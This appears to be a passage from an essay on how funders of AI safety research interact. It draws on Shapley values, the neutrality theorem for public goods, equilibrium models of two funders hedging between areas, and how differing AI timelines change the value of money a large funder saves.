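Parfit considers it a mistake to divide an achievement among everyone who contributed, which he calls the "Share-of-the-Total View". Suppose four people standing on a platform can raise a lift and save 100 trapped miners. If I join them as a fifth, my share is 20 lives. If I go elsewhere and save ten people by myself, my share is only ten, so on this view I should join the rescue. But the other four would save the miners without me, and the ten people would die because I joined.

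The view can also understate a person's effect. In Parfit's second case, rescuing 100 people takes four rescuers, and only four are available, including me. My share would be 25 lives, and I could save 50 people elsewhere. If I go by my share, I will leave, and 50 more people will die than if I had stayed. Parfit's rule is to choose the act that results in the greatest total benefit to people, whoever else helped to cause it. This rule gives the right answer in both cases. For a funder choosing between grants, it is the same as the formula above, which compares what happens with and without each grant.

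### Shapley values

The Shapley value, a concept from the branch of game theory that studies cooperation, divides an achievement in a more careful way. Imagine that the participants join one at a time. Each gets credit for what they add to the group that is already there. What they add can depend on when they join, so the calculation goes through every possible order and takes the average. In symbols, with *n* participants, participant *i*'s share is

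φ(*i*) = (1 / *n*!) × the sum, over all *n*! orders, of [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

where *S* is the group that has joined before *i* in a given order, and *v* is what a group achieves.

The two funders can join the project worth 100 units in either order. If either would have paid for everything, the first to join adds 100 and the second adds nothing. If the project needs both, the first adds nothing and the second adds 100. In both cases each funder averages 50 across the two orders, so the shares add up to 100, whereas the funders' separate claims added up to 0 in the first case and 200 in the second.

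The Shapley value is the only way to divide a total so that the shares add up to it, participants who contribute equally get equal shares, anyone who never adds anything gets nothing, and each participant's share in two separate achievements combined is the sum of their shares in each.

Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, argues that people should maximise their Shapley value instead of their counterfactual value, and applies this to funging. Suppose the Against Malaria Foundation spends $1 million on nets. Without it, DFID, then the British government's aid department, would have spent $500,000 on nets, but it instead spends that money on something half as valuable. Together they do as much good as $1.25 million of nets. The foundation's counterfactual value is $750,000 (the formula gives the same figure with an *f* of 0.5) and DFID's is $250,000, so $250,000 of the total is credited to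 neither. Their Shapley values are $875,000 and $375,000, which add up to the full $1.25 million.

Sempere's main argument uses an example in which two donors, Alice and Bob, have $1,000 each and choose which projects to fund. Project P costs $2,000 and does 15 units of good, while Q and R cost $1,000 each and do 10 units each. If both donors give to P, each has a counterfactual value of 15. If one funds Q and the other funds R, each has a counterfactual value of only 10, although the total good is higher, at 20. Their Shapley values are 7.5 each in the first case and 10 each in the second. Sempere concludes that people who pursue their Shapley value will choose the better plan.

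But Alice can't reach the better plan by herself. If both have given to P and only Alice switches to Q, P fails for lack of money and the total falls from 15 to 10. Her Shapley value also falls, from 7.5 to 5, when calculated Sempere's way, which includes what Bob could have done alone. If Alice were maximising either measure, she would stay with P unless Bob also switched. They can reach the better plan by comparing joint plans, and the total works as well as Shapley values for that comparison.

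More generally, the full group's achievement enters a participant's share only in the orders where that participant joins last, which is one order in *n*. If a choice changes the total but not what any smaller group could have done, it changes the participant's share by 1/*n* of the change in the total. Shapley value and counterfactual value then rank the options the same way. In Parfit's second rescue, for example, a calculation that includes the 50 people I could save alone gives me a Shapley value of 62.5 for joining and 50 for leaving. The difference of 12.5 is a quarter of the 50 extra lives.

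The Shapley value can mislead a funder that looks only at its own share of a project, as the simple shares misled the rescuers. A and B each got 50 units in both versions of their project, but the two versions call for different decisions. If A leaves, the project survives in the version where either funder would pay for everything, but ends in the version that needs both. The Shapley value is useful for dividing credit or money once people have agreed on a plan, but a funder choosing between plans still has to know what would happen under each.

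The shares also depend on who counts as a participant. Sempere imagines a charity that spends $100,000 on vaccination reminders in an Indian state. If the government counts as one participant, the charity pays $0.40 per vaccination credited to it. If the government counts as ten separate bodies, all of them necessary, the cost rises to $2.20, although nothing else has changed. A funder with separate buckets would raise the same problem. If a project needs A and B, each gets half the credit. If it needs B and two of A's buckets, and each bucket counts separately, A gets two-thirds. With many participants, the number of possible orders grows so quickly that exact calculation becomes impractical, so Sempere suggests approximations.

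### Optimising as a community

In 80,000 Hours' portfolio approach, donors first make a plan for the whole community and only then settle credit. Where they risk paying twice for the same result, they should treat all the groups involved as one entity. In the guide's example, the research and promotion then cost $12 together but raise only $10, so donors shouldn't pay for both. 80,000 Hours admits that treating the groups this way can hide real opportunities to draw in money from people who would otherwise have spent it badly.

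The guide has no satisfactory rule for dividing money between the groups. Equal shares reward a group for splitting into two teams, and shares proportional to costs reward waste. Bargaining would favour whoever already has the most money. The guide mentions Shapley values but hasn't evaluated them, and for now it recommends judging how much each group contributed.

Parfit gives a reason to consider joint plans even when no individual can improve matters alone. He argues that an act that benefits nobody by itself can still be what someone ought to do, because it belongs to a set of acts that together benefit people. Alice's move from P to Q is like this, since it helps only if Bob also moves.

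Unlike Alice and Bob, funders with rival models of AI risk disagree about how much good each project does, so they have no single total to maximise. They can still compare joint plans. Suppose that A and B have $1 million each and that the training programme needs $1 million. If neither funds it, A puts everything into Y and B puts everything into X, and A values the result at 8 million units (7 million for Y and 1 million for X). If they split the programme's cost equally and spend the rest on their favourites, A values the result at 14 million (10 million for the programme, 3.5 million for Y and 0.5 million for X). B's figures are the same with X and Y exchanged. Both funders therefore prefer to share the cost, even though they disagree about whether X or Y is better.

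## When other funders' responses cancel a hedge

Two funders who disagree about X and Y, and who can see each other's grants, will each keep adjusting to the other. Economists have studied these adjustments since the 1980s in models of public goods. A public good benefits everyone who values it, whoever pays for it, and alignment research that anyone can read and use is nearly one.

### The neutrality theorem

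Peter Warr proved in 1983 that moving income from one donor to another can leave the supply of a public good unchanged. *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) generalised the result, now called the neutrality theorem. In the paper's model, everyone divides an income between private consumption and gifts to a public good. People care how much they consume and how much of the public good there is, but not who pays for it. Each person knows what the others give and chooses the best response. The outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody would gain by changing only their own.

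Suppose two donors have $100 each, and each gives $30 to a library and keeps $70. A tax official then takes $10 from the first donor and gives it to the second. If the first donor now gives $20 and the second gives $40, each still keeps $70 and the library still gets $60. Neither has a reason to do anything else. Before the transfer, the first donor could choose any combination of money kept and total library funding that added up to $130, which was their own $100 plus the other donor's $30. Afterwards they have $90 and the other donor gives $40, so the total is still $130. The first donor therefore has the same options as before, and the same combination is still the best one.

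Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020) set out the theorem's limits in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*, a review of the work that followed it. The transfer has to be between people who already contribute, and nobody may lose more than they were giving. If the official took $40 from the first donor, that donor would have only $60 left and couldn't keep consuming $70 even by giving nothing. The donor would stop contributing, and the library's total would change.

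Government grants can have the same result. If a government taxes contributors $10 and gives the money to the library, the contributors cut their own gifts by $10, so *f* is 1.

A hedge involves at least two public goods, and *On the Private Provision of Two or More Public Goods* (Cornes and Itaya, 2010) extended the theorem to that case. Their 2004 working paper, *Models with Two or More Public Goods*, has an example with two donors and two public goods, X and Y. The donors' combined income is set at $90 million here for simplicity. The first donor wants twice as much money in X as in Y, and the second wants the reverse. If the first has $75 million and the second has $15 million, the first gives $40 million to X and $15 million to Y, and the second gives $5 million to Y. If $10 million then moves from the first donor to the second, the first cuts its gift to Y to $5 million and the second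 raises its own to $15 million, so X still gets $40 million and Y $20 million.

These donors have only Y in common, but that is enough to keep both totals unchanged. Two donors who fund nothing in common can also offset each other if another donor shares an area with each of them. Suppose the first and second donors both fund one area, and the second and third both fund another. If income moves from the first donor to the third, the second can shift money between the two areas to make up the difference. Cornes and Itaya show that the totals stay the same as long as the transfer is small enough for everyone to keep funding the areas they share.

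### Two funders and two areas

Unlike the donors in these models, foundations can't spend their budgets on themselves. The following two-area model is a new illustration, not a published result. It keeps the theorem's other assumptions but gives each funder a fixed budget to divide between X and Y. The closest published model is in *Coordinating Charitable Donations* (Brandt, Greger and colleagues, 2023), which studies donors with fixed budgets and any number of charities. The paper proves that an equilibrium always exists and that each charity's total is the same in every equilibrium, including when donors value totals logarithmically.

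X and Y now also stand for the total spending on each area. As before, a funder with credence *p* in the very-hard-alignment model values the field at *p* ln X + (1 − *p*) ln Y and wants a share *p* of all the money to go to X. Each funder sees the other's grants and can change its own at any time.

Suppose A has $40 million and B has $60 million. A gives the two models equal credence, so it wants $50 million of the combined budget to go to X. B has a credence of 0.4 in the model that favors X, so it wants $40 million to go there. If A splits its budget evenly, it gives X $20 million, and B adds $20 million to reach its target. If A puts everything into X, B gives X nothing. If A puts everything into Y, B gives X $40 million. In all three cases, X ends up with $40 million and Y with $60 million. B moves a dollar from X to Y for each dollar that A moves from Y to X, so A's decision to hedge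 has no effect on the field's overall allocation.

B cancels A's choice of area, but A's money still helps. If A gave X $10 million of new money, the field would have $110 million, and B would want $44 million of it in X. B would move $6 million from X to Y, so X would gain $4 million and Y would gain $6 million. The offset fraction is 0.6 for new money and 1 for money that A moves from Y to X.

B's power to cancel runs out when it has nothing left to withdraw. Suppose the two funders have $50 million each and the same credences as before:

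| A gives X ($ million) | B gives X | Total for X | Total for Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| 25 | 15 | 40 | 60 |
| 40 | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

If A splits its budget evenly, B completely cancels the effect. But if A puts its whole budget into X, total funding for X rises to $50 million, which is what A wanted. The offset fraction is 1 for A's first $40 million and 0 for its last $10 million.

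### The general rule

Three numbers determine where the field ends up: A's ideal total for X, B's ideal total for X, and the whole budget of whichever funder is keener on X. In equilibrium, X gets the middle one of the three. In symbols,

X = median(*p*<sub>A</sub>*T*, *p*<sub>B</sub>*T*, *K*)

where *T* is all the money in the field and *K* is the keener funder's budget.

To see why, suppose X's total lies between the two ideals. The keener funder wants more in X, so it puts its whole budget, *K*, there, while the other funder wants less and puts everything into Y. X therefore gets exactly *K*, which is possible only if *K* also lies between the two ideals. If *K* is below both, the keener funder spends everything on X and the other funder adds enough to reach the lower ideal. If *K* is above both, the keener funder stops when X reaches the higher ideal and spends the rest on Y.

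When A had $40 million and B had $60 million, the three numbers were 50, 40 and 40, so X got $40 million. When each had $50 million, the numbers were 50, 40 and 50, so X got $50 million. The rule also covers the earlier example, where A had $60 million and B, with $40 million, wanted 80% of the field in X. The numbers there are 50, 80 and 40, so X gets A's ideal of $50 million, with A giving the missing $10 million.

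The logarithmic values give a rough estimate of A's loss from the cancellation. A funder that considers both models equally likely values a field split $40 million to $60 million as highly as an evenly divided field of $98 million (twice the square root of 40 × 60). For A, B's response is therefore equivalent to the field losing about 2% of its money, a loss that a funder may reasonably ignore.

The loss is larger when A faces a much bigger funder that strongly disagrees. Suppose A has $20 million, and B has $80 million and wants only $10 million in X. Under the rule, A gives its full $20 million to X and B gives X nothing. A values this 20/80 split as much as an evenly divided field of $80 million. If A instead divided its budget evenly, X would get $10 million from A and still nothing from B. A would value that 10/90 split as much as an evenly divided field of $60 million, so its loss would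 double from $20 million to $40 million.

It doesn't matter which funder moves first, provided that it anticipates the other's response. If either funder announces its grants first and the other then adjusts, the first can do no better than the equilibrium total. But a first mover that doesn't anticipate the response can do worse, as A does when both funders have $50 million and A splits its money evenly.

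### Why at most one of the two funders hedges

In each of these equilibria, at least one funder puts its whole budget into a single area, as must happen whenever the two ideals differ. A funder paying for both areas can move a dollar in either direction, so it is satisfied only when X is exactly at its ideal. If both funders paid for both areas, X would have to match two different ideals at once.

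In the 40/60 example, A's even split led B to give $20 million to X and $40 million to Y, so both funders were hedging. But that was not an equilibrium, because A still wanted more in X. A would keep moving money into X and B would keep taking money out until A had nothing left in Y. The field's split between X and Y would then be the same as at the start, with A paying for all of X and B for all of Y.

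Economists have found the same pattern in models with private consumption. *Are Two Public Goods Too Many?* (Iritani and Yamamoto, 2004) argues that two or more people will almost never fund the same two public goods in equilibrium. In its example with two donors, this happens only if both want the same ratio between the goods. *On the Maximum Number of Players* (Nakagawa, 2019) extends the result to any number of donors and areas. If there are *J* areas and everyone's preferences differ, at most *J* − 1 donors will generally fund more than one area. With two areas and a hundred donors, at most one donor will generally hedge.

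A funder that pays for two areas must think the next dollar does equal good in both, which fixes the ratio between the two areas' total funding. Three areas have only two independent ratios, because the third follows from the others. Two funders with different views can each fix one of them, but if a third funder also paid for two areas, the ratio it required would generally conflict with the other two.

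In a two-area field, only the funder in the middle can hedge. Suppose three funders have $100 million between them. One has $30 million and wants 80% of the field's money in X, another has $30 million and wants 20% in X, and A has $40 million and wants 50% in X. The first puts everything into X, the second puts everything into Y, and A splits its budget evenly, so the field ends at 50/50. The other two can't cancel A's hedge because each has already put its whole budget into the area it favours. A's even split works because the other two budgets are equal. If the funder that favours X had $40 million and the one that favours Y had $20 million, A would have to give $10 million to X and $30 million to Y to keep the field at 50/50.

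Funders who disagree but both fund both areas year after year are not behaving as the model predicts. They may not know enough about each other's grants, or they may want a presence in both areas for reasons unrelated to total funding. Many funders hedging at once is a sign that they aren't fully offsetting one another.

### A priority that both funders share

When only X and Y are at stake, the equilibrium total always lies between the two funders' ideals, so shifting money between X and Y brings the field closer to one funder's ideal and further from the other's. Kamo (2009), in *Nash Equilibrium Allocations in a Multiple Public Goods Economy*, proves more generally that when budgets can only go to two public goods, every equilibrium is Pareto optimal, meaning that no reallocation would make one funder better off without making another worse off. This is no longer guaranteed with three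 or more areas.

Let Z be a shared priority, such as the programme that trains new alignment researchers. A now values X and Z equally and Y not at all, so it values the field at ½ ln X + ½ ln Z. B values Y and Z equally and X not at all. Each funder has $50 million.

If they act separately, A moves money until X and Z have the same total, and B does the same with Y and Z, so all three areas get $33.3 million each. A provides all the money for X, B provides all the money for Y, and each gives Z $16.7 million. Both would prefer that each give Z $25 million, which would leave $50 million for Z and $25 million each for X and Y. For A, this would be as good as a 6% increase in funding for both X and Z, and B would gain just as much. Brandt and colleagues give the same example with smaller numbers, in which two donors with 6 units each fund three charities at 4, 4 and 4, although both prefer 3,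 6 and 3.

Z gets too little because neither funder counts the benefit to the other of its grants to Z. When X and Z each have $33.3 million, A values another dollar for either equally, so it has no reason to move a dollar from X to Z, even though B would gain if it did. If A moved a dollar from X to Z and B moved one from Y to Z, each funder would gain from the other's dollar and lose almost nothing by moving its own.

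A can't achieve this alone. If it gives Z an extra dollar, B will move 50 cents from Z to Y, which A considers worthless. Funders acting independently can therefore underfund the thing they agree on, even when each spends a third of its budget on it. An agreement to share the cost could correct this.

The shortfall grows with the number of funders. Suppose *n* funders have equal budgets totalling *T*, and each values Z as much as its own favourite area. Acting separately, they give Z a total of *T*/(*n* + 1), but they would all prefer to give it half of *T*. With $100 million in the field, four funders would give Z $20 million and nine would give it $10 million, although in both cases they would all be better off with $50 million in Z.

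A funder can also gain by hiding its interest in the shared priority. If A convinces B that it cares only about X and puts its whole $50 million there, B will split its money evenly between Y and Z. X then gets $50 million, and Y and Z get $25 million each. A likes this exactly as much as the cooperative plan, but B is much worse off. If B does the same with Y, however, Z gets nothing, and both funders lose something they value highly. Who commits first therefore matters a great deal here, unlike in a field with only X and Y.

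The shared priority also links the two funders in the way Cornes and Itaya describe. Suppose a new donor gives $10 million to X. A withdraws $6.7 million from X and gives it to Z. B then needs to give Z less, so it moves $3.3 million from Z to Y. Each of the three areas ends up with $36.7 million. A third of the new donor's money has in effect gone to Y, even though A, the only funder that reacted directly to the gift, doesn't fund Y.

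How far short Z falls depends on how quickly returns diminish. The logarithm assumes that extra money for Z can make up for less money in X. If A thinks the two are useful only in fixed proportions (e.g. new researchers are no use without a theory programme to employ them), it will care only about whichever area has less. Raising Z to $50 million would then not compensate for cutting X to $25 million. Brandt and colleagues prove that when every donor has preferences of this kind, the equilibrium is Pareto optimal, so a shared priority isn't underfunded. If returns didn't diminish at all, A and B would both prefer to put the entire $100 million into Z, but Z would get only half of that if each funder split its money evenly.

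Kamo shows that an equilibrium is Pareto optimal if at least one funder is a generalist who gives to every area that receives money, because the totals must already be the ones that funder considers best. That doesn't help A and B much, since both might still want more money in Z and the generalist would object.

### When the assumptions fail

Few real funders meet all the assumptions of the two-area model. In the 40/60 example, A has $40 million and wants half the field's funding in X, while B has $60 million and wants 40% in X. The example is a good test of each assumption because B cancels everything A does.

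B can respond only to grants that it knows about or expects. If B wrongly assumes that A will put everything into Y, it will give X $40 million, and A can then bring X to $50 million by adding $10 million. A hedge therefore tends to survive when other funders are poorly informed, though perhaps not for long. Brandt and colleagues show that donors who take turns responding to one another's latest gifts approach the equilibrium without stating their preferences. In one example, two donors reach it after two turns each. One has $900 and supports three charities, and the other has $100 and supports one of those and a fourth. The smaller donor first splits its money evenly. The larger donor then raises its three charities to about $317 each, the smaller donor moves everything to the fourth charity, and the larger donor evens out its three at $300 each.

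People may take longer than that to adjust. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Professor S. Nageeb Ali, May 9, 2016* (2016), the economist considered what would happen if Good Ventures filled whatever gaps individual donors left at GiveWell's recommended charities. Ali thought it might not matter for a couple of years, but that donors would eventually realise their gifts made no difference. Ali said that people in experiments also take time to adjust to new incentives, but move towards the predicted equilibrium. A funder could try to slow this by keeping its plans quiet. GiveWell considered announcing a fundraising target for individual donors without revealing what it had recommended that Good Ventures give, but found that this conflicted with its commitment to transparency.

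A funder can respond to A's policy without having seen A's grants. If A publishes a rule of always dividing its money evenly, B can take this into account before A makes any grants.

Commitments that B can't take back also protect A's hedge. Suppose B has promised $20 million to X for the next three years. A can give X $30 million and Y $10 million, which brings the field to 50/50, and B can't withdraw anything in response. Coefficient Giving's $108 million in unconditional funding for Resolution is a commitment of this kind, since a new donor's gift wouldn't reduce it. The protection ends when the funder decides on its next grant, because it can then give less. A's own commitments don't protect its hedge if B can still move its money, because B will take them into account.

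If budgets for AI safety aren't fixed, money that B withdraws can leave the field. Suppose B also supports other causes and wants total spending on X, Y and those causes in the ratio 20:30:50. If A gives X an extra $10 million, B withdraws $8 million from X and puts $3 million into Y and $5 million into the other causes. When B could spend only on X and Y, it withdrew just $6 million, all of which stayed in AI safety. The larger offset makes the gift worth less to A, unless A values B's other causes. But if the gift persuades B that the field deserves more money, B may increase its total for AI safety, and X may get some of the increase.

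The model also assumes that funders don't care whose money pays for the work. Many do, because they enjoy giving, want credit, or want staff who know the area. Such a funder will keep some grants that it would otherwise withdraw. If B insists on keeping at least $10 million in X, then A can put its whole $40 million there and B will offset only the first $30 million, which brings the field to 50/50.

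Social norms can reverse the response. Faias and colleagues describe a model by the economist Robert Sugden in which people feel obliged to match others' contributions, up to the amount they think everyone ought to give. A foundation that followed such a norm might respond to A's grant in X by giving more to X, which would make *f* negative.

When a project needs a minimum sum, one funder's contribution can either displace other funders' money or attract it. Suppose X consists of one research institute, which needs $40 million and is useless with less. If B is willing to pay for all of it, B will cover whatever A doesn't, and A's choice still makes no difference to the field. But if B is willing to pay at most $25 million, the institute won't exist without A. A contribution of $15 million from A then brings in $25 million that B would otherwise have spent on Y, so the offset fraction is about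 −1.7. Near a threshold, a small change in what one funder is willing to pay can therefore turn complete cancellation into strong crowding in.

Finally, some funders can't move money between X and Y because their founders, donors or trustees have restricted its use. If B's founding documents require it to spend $20 million on X and $40 million on Y, A can treat both sums as given and bring X to $50 million with $30 million of its own. A restriction on A has the opposite effect. In the example where both funders have $50 million, A must put everything into X to get its ideal division of the field. If A instead has separate budgets of $25 million for X and $25 million for Y, and can't move money between them, X stays at $40 million.

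## Offsetting through delayed spending when AI timelines differ

In the examples so far, a funder that withdrew money from one area immediately spent it on another. It could also save the money. If A pays for research in X that B was going to fund, B might end the year with more in the bank, and might later spend it on X.

A delay like this matters mainly because B may not be able to buy the same AI safety work later. Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Research into making it safe can't help once an unsafe version has taken over, and any money B still holds then may be worthless. Funders with rival models of AI risk can disagree about when a takeover would happen and about what money could do afterwards. If humans lose influence gradually, for example, donations might still help for years.

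### Money left over when AI arrives

*Calculating how much small donors funge with money that will never be spent* (Tristan Cook, 2022) estimates how much a small donor should discount the value of a gift for this reason. The post uses global health as its example because Open Philanthropy had been clear about its spending rate and its standard for grants in that area.

Suppose a large funder makes sure the best opportunity is fully funded each year. A donor who gives $1,000 to that opportunity saves the large funder $1,000. The funder spends its capital in equal yearly amounts over *N* years, and it spends the extra $1,000 on the same schedule. If AI makes giving useless after *T* years, the funder will have spent a fraction *T*/*N* of the extra money by then, or all of it if *T* is larger than *N*. With *N* = 20 and *T* = 5, it spends an extra $50 a year for five years, or $250 in total,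 and the other $750 is still unspent when giving becomes useless.

The donor could instead choose something that falls below the large funder's standard, where a gift displaces nobody's money. Cook assumes that the same opportunities are available every year, so the donor should prefer this alternative if

value per dollar of the alternative > (*T*/*N*) × value per dollar of the large funder's choice

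with 1 in place of *T*/*N* if the funder runs out first. If the large funder's choice does 10 units of good per dollar, *N* is 20 and *T* is 5, any alternative worth more than 2.5 units is better.

A donor who is unsure about *T* has to average the fraction spent in time over the possible dates, rather than calculate it from the average date. Suppose AI is equally likely to arrive in 5 years or in 35. The funder spends a quarter of its money in time in the first case and all of it in the second, so the average is 62.5%. Using the average date of 20 years would give 100%, which is too high because the extra years in the late case don't let the funder spend more than it has.

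Cook took AI timelines from the forecasting site Metaculus, which then gave a 25% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level AI) by 2029 and 50% by 2039. Using these dates and a guess about Open Philanthropy's spending, Cook estimated that a gift to GiveWell's top charities was worth 55% of its apparent value. For a donor who expected AGI sooner, with a 25% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2030, the figure was about 35%.

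Open Philanthropy expected GiveWell's marginal grants to do 7 to 8 times as much good per dollar as giving people cash. By the rule above, a small donor should therefore have accepted any opportunity worth more than about 4 times cash (55% of 7 to 8), or about 2.6 times with the shorter timelines. The post recommends opportunities worth 5 to 7 times cash, so its lower limit is stricter than the model requires. The model's threshold would be higher if the large funder offset only part of the gift. With an offset fraction of 0.5, the gift keeps 77.5% of its value and the threshold rises to between 5.4 and 6.2 times cash. Cook was confident that the effect is real but thought it probably smaller than the model suggests.

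Another funder's delayed spending can cancel most of a hedge against early AI. Suppose A gives $10 million to urgent work on Y in case AI arrives in five years, and B, which would otherwise have paid for that work, saves the money and spends it evenly over 20 years. If AI arrives in five years, A's gift has added only $2.5 million to the field's spending by then. The gift adds the full $10 million only if AI takes 20 years or more, so most of the extra work happens only if AI arrives later than A was preparing for.

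### How quickly the large funder spends what it saves

The 55% figure depends heavily on *N*. Open Philanthropy wrote in July 2022 that its best strategy for grants like GiveWell's was to spend 8–10% of the relevant assets each year. If it spent that share of the starting capital every year, the money would last 10 to 12.5 years. Cook estimated the organisation's past rate at 2–5%, at which the money would last 20 to 50 years. He gave the organisation only about a one-in-five chance of reaching its target.

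These figures and the Metaculus forecasts are now out of date. But the model still has to assume something about how a funder treats an unexpected saving. Cook assumes that the funder spreads it evenly over its remaining years. If the funder instead kept its yearly spending fixed and lasted a little longer, it would spend the freed $1,000 last, and with *N* = 20 the money would do nothing unless AI took more than 20 years to arrive.

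The funder might also spend the freed money at once. Open Philanthropy's stated plan was to set its standard so that the opportunities that met it added up to 8–10% of assets. If it applied that target to its own giving, it would respond to a small donor's gift by lowering its standard slightly and making one more grant the same year. The freed money would then go to the next item on its list, as in the ordinary case.

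Cook expects the discount only when the small donor has shorter timelines than the large funder, or when the large funder spends too slowly. A funder that shared the donor's timelines and planned well would raise its spending until a dollar saved was worth as much as a dollar spent. It would still have money left if AI came early, because savings are wasted in some futures but unusually valuable in others. In Michael Dickens's simple 2021 model, described in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the best spending rate was only 5% a year even with a 50% chance of AGI within a decade. That rate leaves at least half the money unspent after ten years. Unspent money is therefore weak evidence that a funder has planned badly.

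How much good a grant does may also depend on when advanced AI arrives. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends weighting each timeline by its probability and by how much a given strategy would achieve in it. In the example with 5 and 35 years, if a grant today does three times as much good when AI comes early, the early case counts for more and the average falls from 62.5% to about 44%. If the grant does three times as much good when AI comes late, the average rises to 81%.

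### Patient and impatient funders

In Cook's model, only the small donor is strategic. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2021) studies funders who all respond to one another. They support a single public good from fixed budgets, which they can spend or invest at any time. Spending at any one moment has diminishing returns. The funders differ only in their discount rates, meaning how much less they value a benefit for each year it is delayed.

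Different AI timelines can have much the same effect as the different discount rates in Trammell's paper, which isn't about AI. A funder that sees a constant yearly chance of giving becoming useless should discount later spending at that rate. An even chance of this happening within five years implies a rate of about 13% a year, and an even chance within 20 years implies about 3.4%. A funder that expects AI later will therefore act as if it were more patient.

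Spending in each year is in effect a separate public good, so funders divide up the years much as they divided up X and Y. In the simplest settings, Trammell finds that less patient funders spend only in the early years and more patient ones only later. The less patient funders think the early years matter most, so they fund them until their money runs out. The more patient funders think those years already get too much, so they invest their money and take over afterwards.

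If funders did divide up the years this way, Cook's problem would disappear, because a patient funder that gives nothing today has nothing to withdraw when a small donor gives more. A small donor's gift lets a funder save more for later only if that funder is paying for the same work now.

Timing also gives the impatient funder what Trammell calls a "first-mover advantage". The earlier example with a shared priority shows this if the three areas are replaced with three dates. Suppose two funders have $50 million each and earn nothing on their savings. The impatient one cares equally about the first and second dates, and the patient one cares equally about the second and third. If both had to commit to a plan at the start, each date would get $33.3 million. Without that commitment, the impatient funder can spend its whole $50 million at the first date, and the patient funder then gives $25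 million to each of the other two. Compared with the committed plan, the impatient funder does as well as if both its dates had received 6% more money, while the patient funder's dates each get 25% less.

The patient funder might threaten to leave the second date unfunded, but in this short example it would have no reason to carry out the threat once the other funder had spent its money. Threats can work in Trammell's full model, where funders continually react to everything that has happened so far. That model has many equilibria, some of them Pareto optimal, whereas the version in which funders commit to their plans in advance has only one, which is not Pareto optimal.

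Trammell mostly advises patient funders to invest, and in many cases to spend nothing for a long time. The advice is strongest for a small patient funder in a field of impatient ones. Its money would add very little in the early years, when others are spending heavily, but could be most of what is available later. As its share of the initial money shrinks towards zero, the benefit of investing, compared with spending at a less patient pace, typically grows without limit. An earlier paper, *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell, 2020), also warned that such a funder has to consider how its spending schedule will change other funders' schedules.

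Trammell helped develop a fund based on this idea. Inside Philanthropy (2021) reported that he expected it to do the most good after "a really sharp spike in need or a fall in funding". A small donor's gift that displaces money from such a fund would keep less of its value than the 55% in Cook's example, because the fund may hold the displaced money for decades.

The paper's most extreme case is investing for centuries, which makes sense only for a funder that expects its money to remain useful for that long. If there is a 50% chance in each five-year period that giving becomes useless, the money has about a 0.1% chance of still being useful after 50 years. That rises to about 18% if the periods are 20 years long.

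Large differences in patience can also change how funders respond to each other's gifts when a project needs a fixed sum before it does any good. In *Heterogeneity, impatience, and dynamic private provision of a discrete public good*, Bhattacharya, Tokovenko and Sardana (2017) find that if contributors differ enough in impatience, the impatient ones give less when others give more, while the patient ones give more. An early gift to a new research institute might therefore lead a patient funder to give more and an impatient one to give less.

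### Whether money stays useful

The claim that AI's arrival makes money useless is the most disputed part of Cook's model. A commenter pointed out that Metaculus gave a chance of about 25% that at least 15 years would pass between AGI and massive economic growth. Cook replied with an extended formula:

value of a freed dollar = *T*/*N* + (1 − *T*/*N*) × *p* × *c*

Here *p* is the probability of a slow transition, in which the funder can still spend what is left, and *c* is how much good a dollar does then relative to now. With *p* around 0.4, the extension raised the 55% by about five percentage points. Cook thought *c* was almost certainly below 1 in global health. Spending quickly means accepting worse opportunities, and many of the best health programmes deliver their benefits over years that might not come.

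In AI safety, *c* could be higher. In another model, Cook supposed that a "fire alarm" would warn funders that AGI was close. They could then spend the rest of their money, and safety research might bring higher returns then than before. This would require funders to recognise the alarm in time and researchers to be able to use a sudden large increase in funding. In a February 2025 comment on *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*, Cook still guessed that capital would most likely not be useful after superintelligence and favoured more aggressive giving. Another commenter replied that animals might still need help after AGI and that savings might have grown a great deal by then.

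In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, an informal conversation from 2026, Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson have since made a much bolder case for saving most philanthropic money until the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. They think investments could plausibly grow 10 to 100 times. AI workers could then replace human staff, so organisations would no longer struggle to hire, and donors could direct these workers to neglected problems such as biodefence and interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models). Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026) also covers ways to spend money after superintelligence.

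On this view, if a donor's gift frees up a large funder's money and the funder saves it, that money might do more good than the donor expected. But MacAskill worries that large-scale giving may require years of real-world learning that AI can't speed up. Forethought also thinks the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors.

In *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, published by the funding platform Manifund, Carol N (2026) objects that other donors' fortunes will grow just as fast. In Carol N's illustration, a billion dollars might be half of all philanthropic funding this year. If it grows tenfold, it becomes $10 billion in a field that spends a trillion a year. The donor's share falls from 50% to 1%, so if impact is proportional to that share, waiting makes the money 50 times less effective. The figures are invented, but much of the new money does come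 from AI companies. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* includes a rough estimate of $400 billion in philanthropic assets linked to OpenAI and Anthropic.

The table applies Cook's extended formula to these views, with *N* = 20 and *T* = 5. The formula multiplies the value of leftover money by any growth before the funder spends it.

| What happens to leftover money | Value of a leftover dollar | Value of a freed dollar |
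|---|---|---|
| It does nothing | 0 | 0.25 |
| 40% chance of being usable, then half as effective as today | 0.2 | 0.40 |
| The same, after growing tenfold | 2 | 1.75 |
| Tenfold growth, with the share of funding falling as in Carol N's example | 0.02 | 0.27 |

A freed dollar is worth less than a dollar given today whenever a leftover dollar is worth less than 1. Tenfold growth reverses Cook's conclusion in the third row, but in the fourth row, growth in everyone else's money cancels nearly all of the gain.

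Growth in a funder's capital can also increase the amount left unspent. If capital grows tenfold and yearly spending stays the same, *N* rises from 20 to 200, and the funder will have spent only 2.5% of its money after five years. Cook avoided this by assuming that good opportunities become more expensive as quickly as capital grows. The funder could also raise its spending tenfold, but it would need staff and grantees who can handle ten times as much money. Carol N argues that this takes years of practice, and that giving now helps build the organisations that will need large sums later.

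According to Carol N, a draft by MacAskill suggested that a large donor might give about 5% of its current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029, whereas Manifund would have it give 30–50%.

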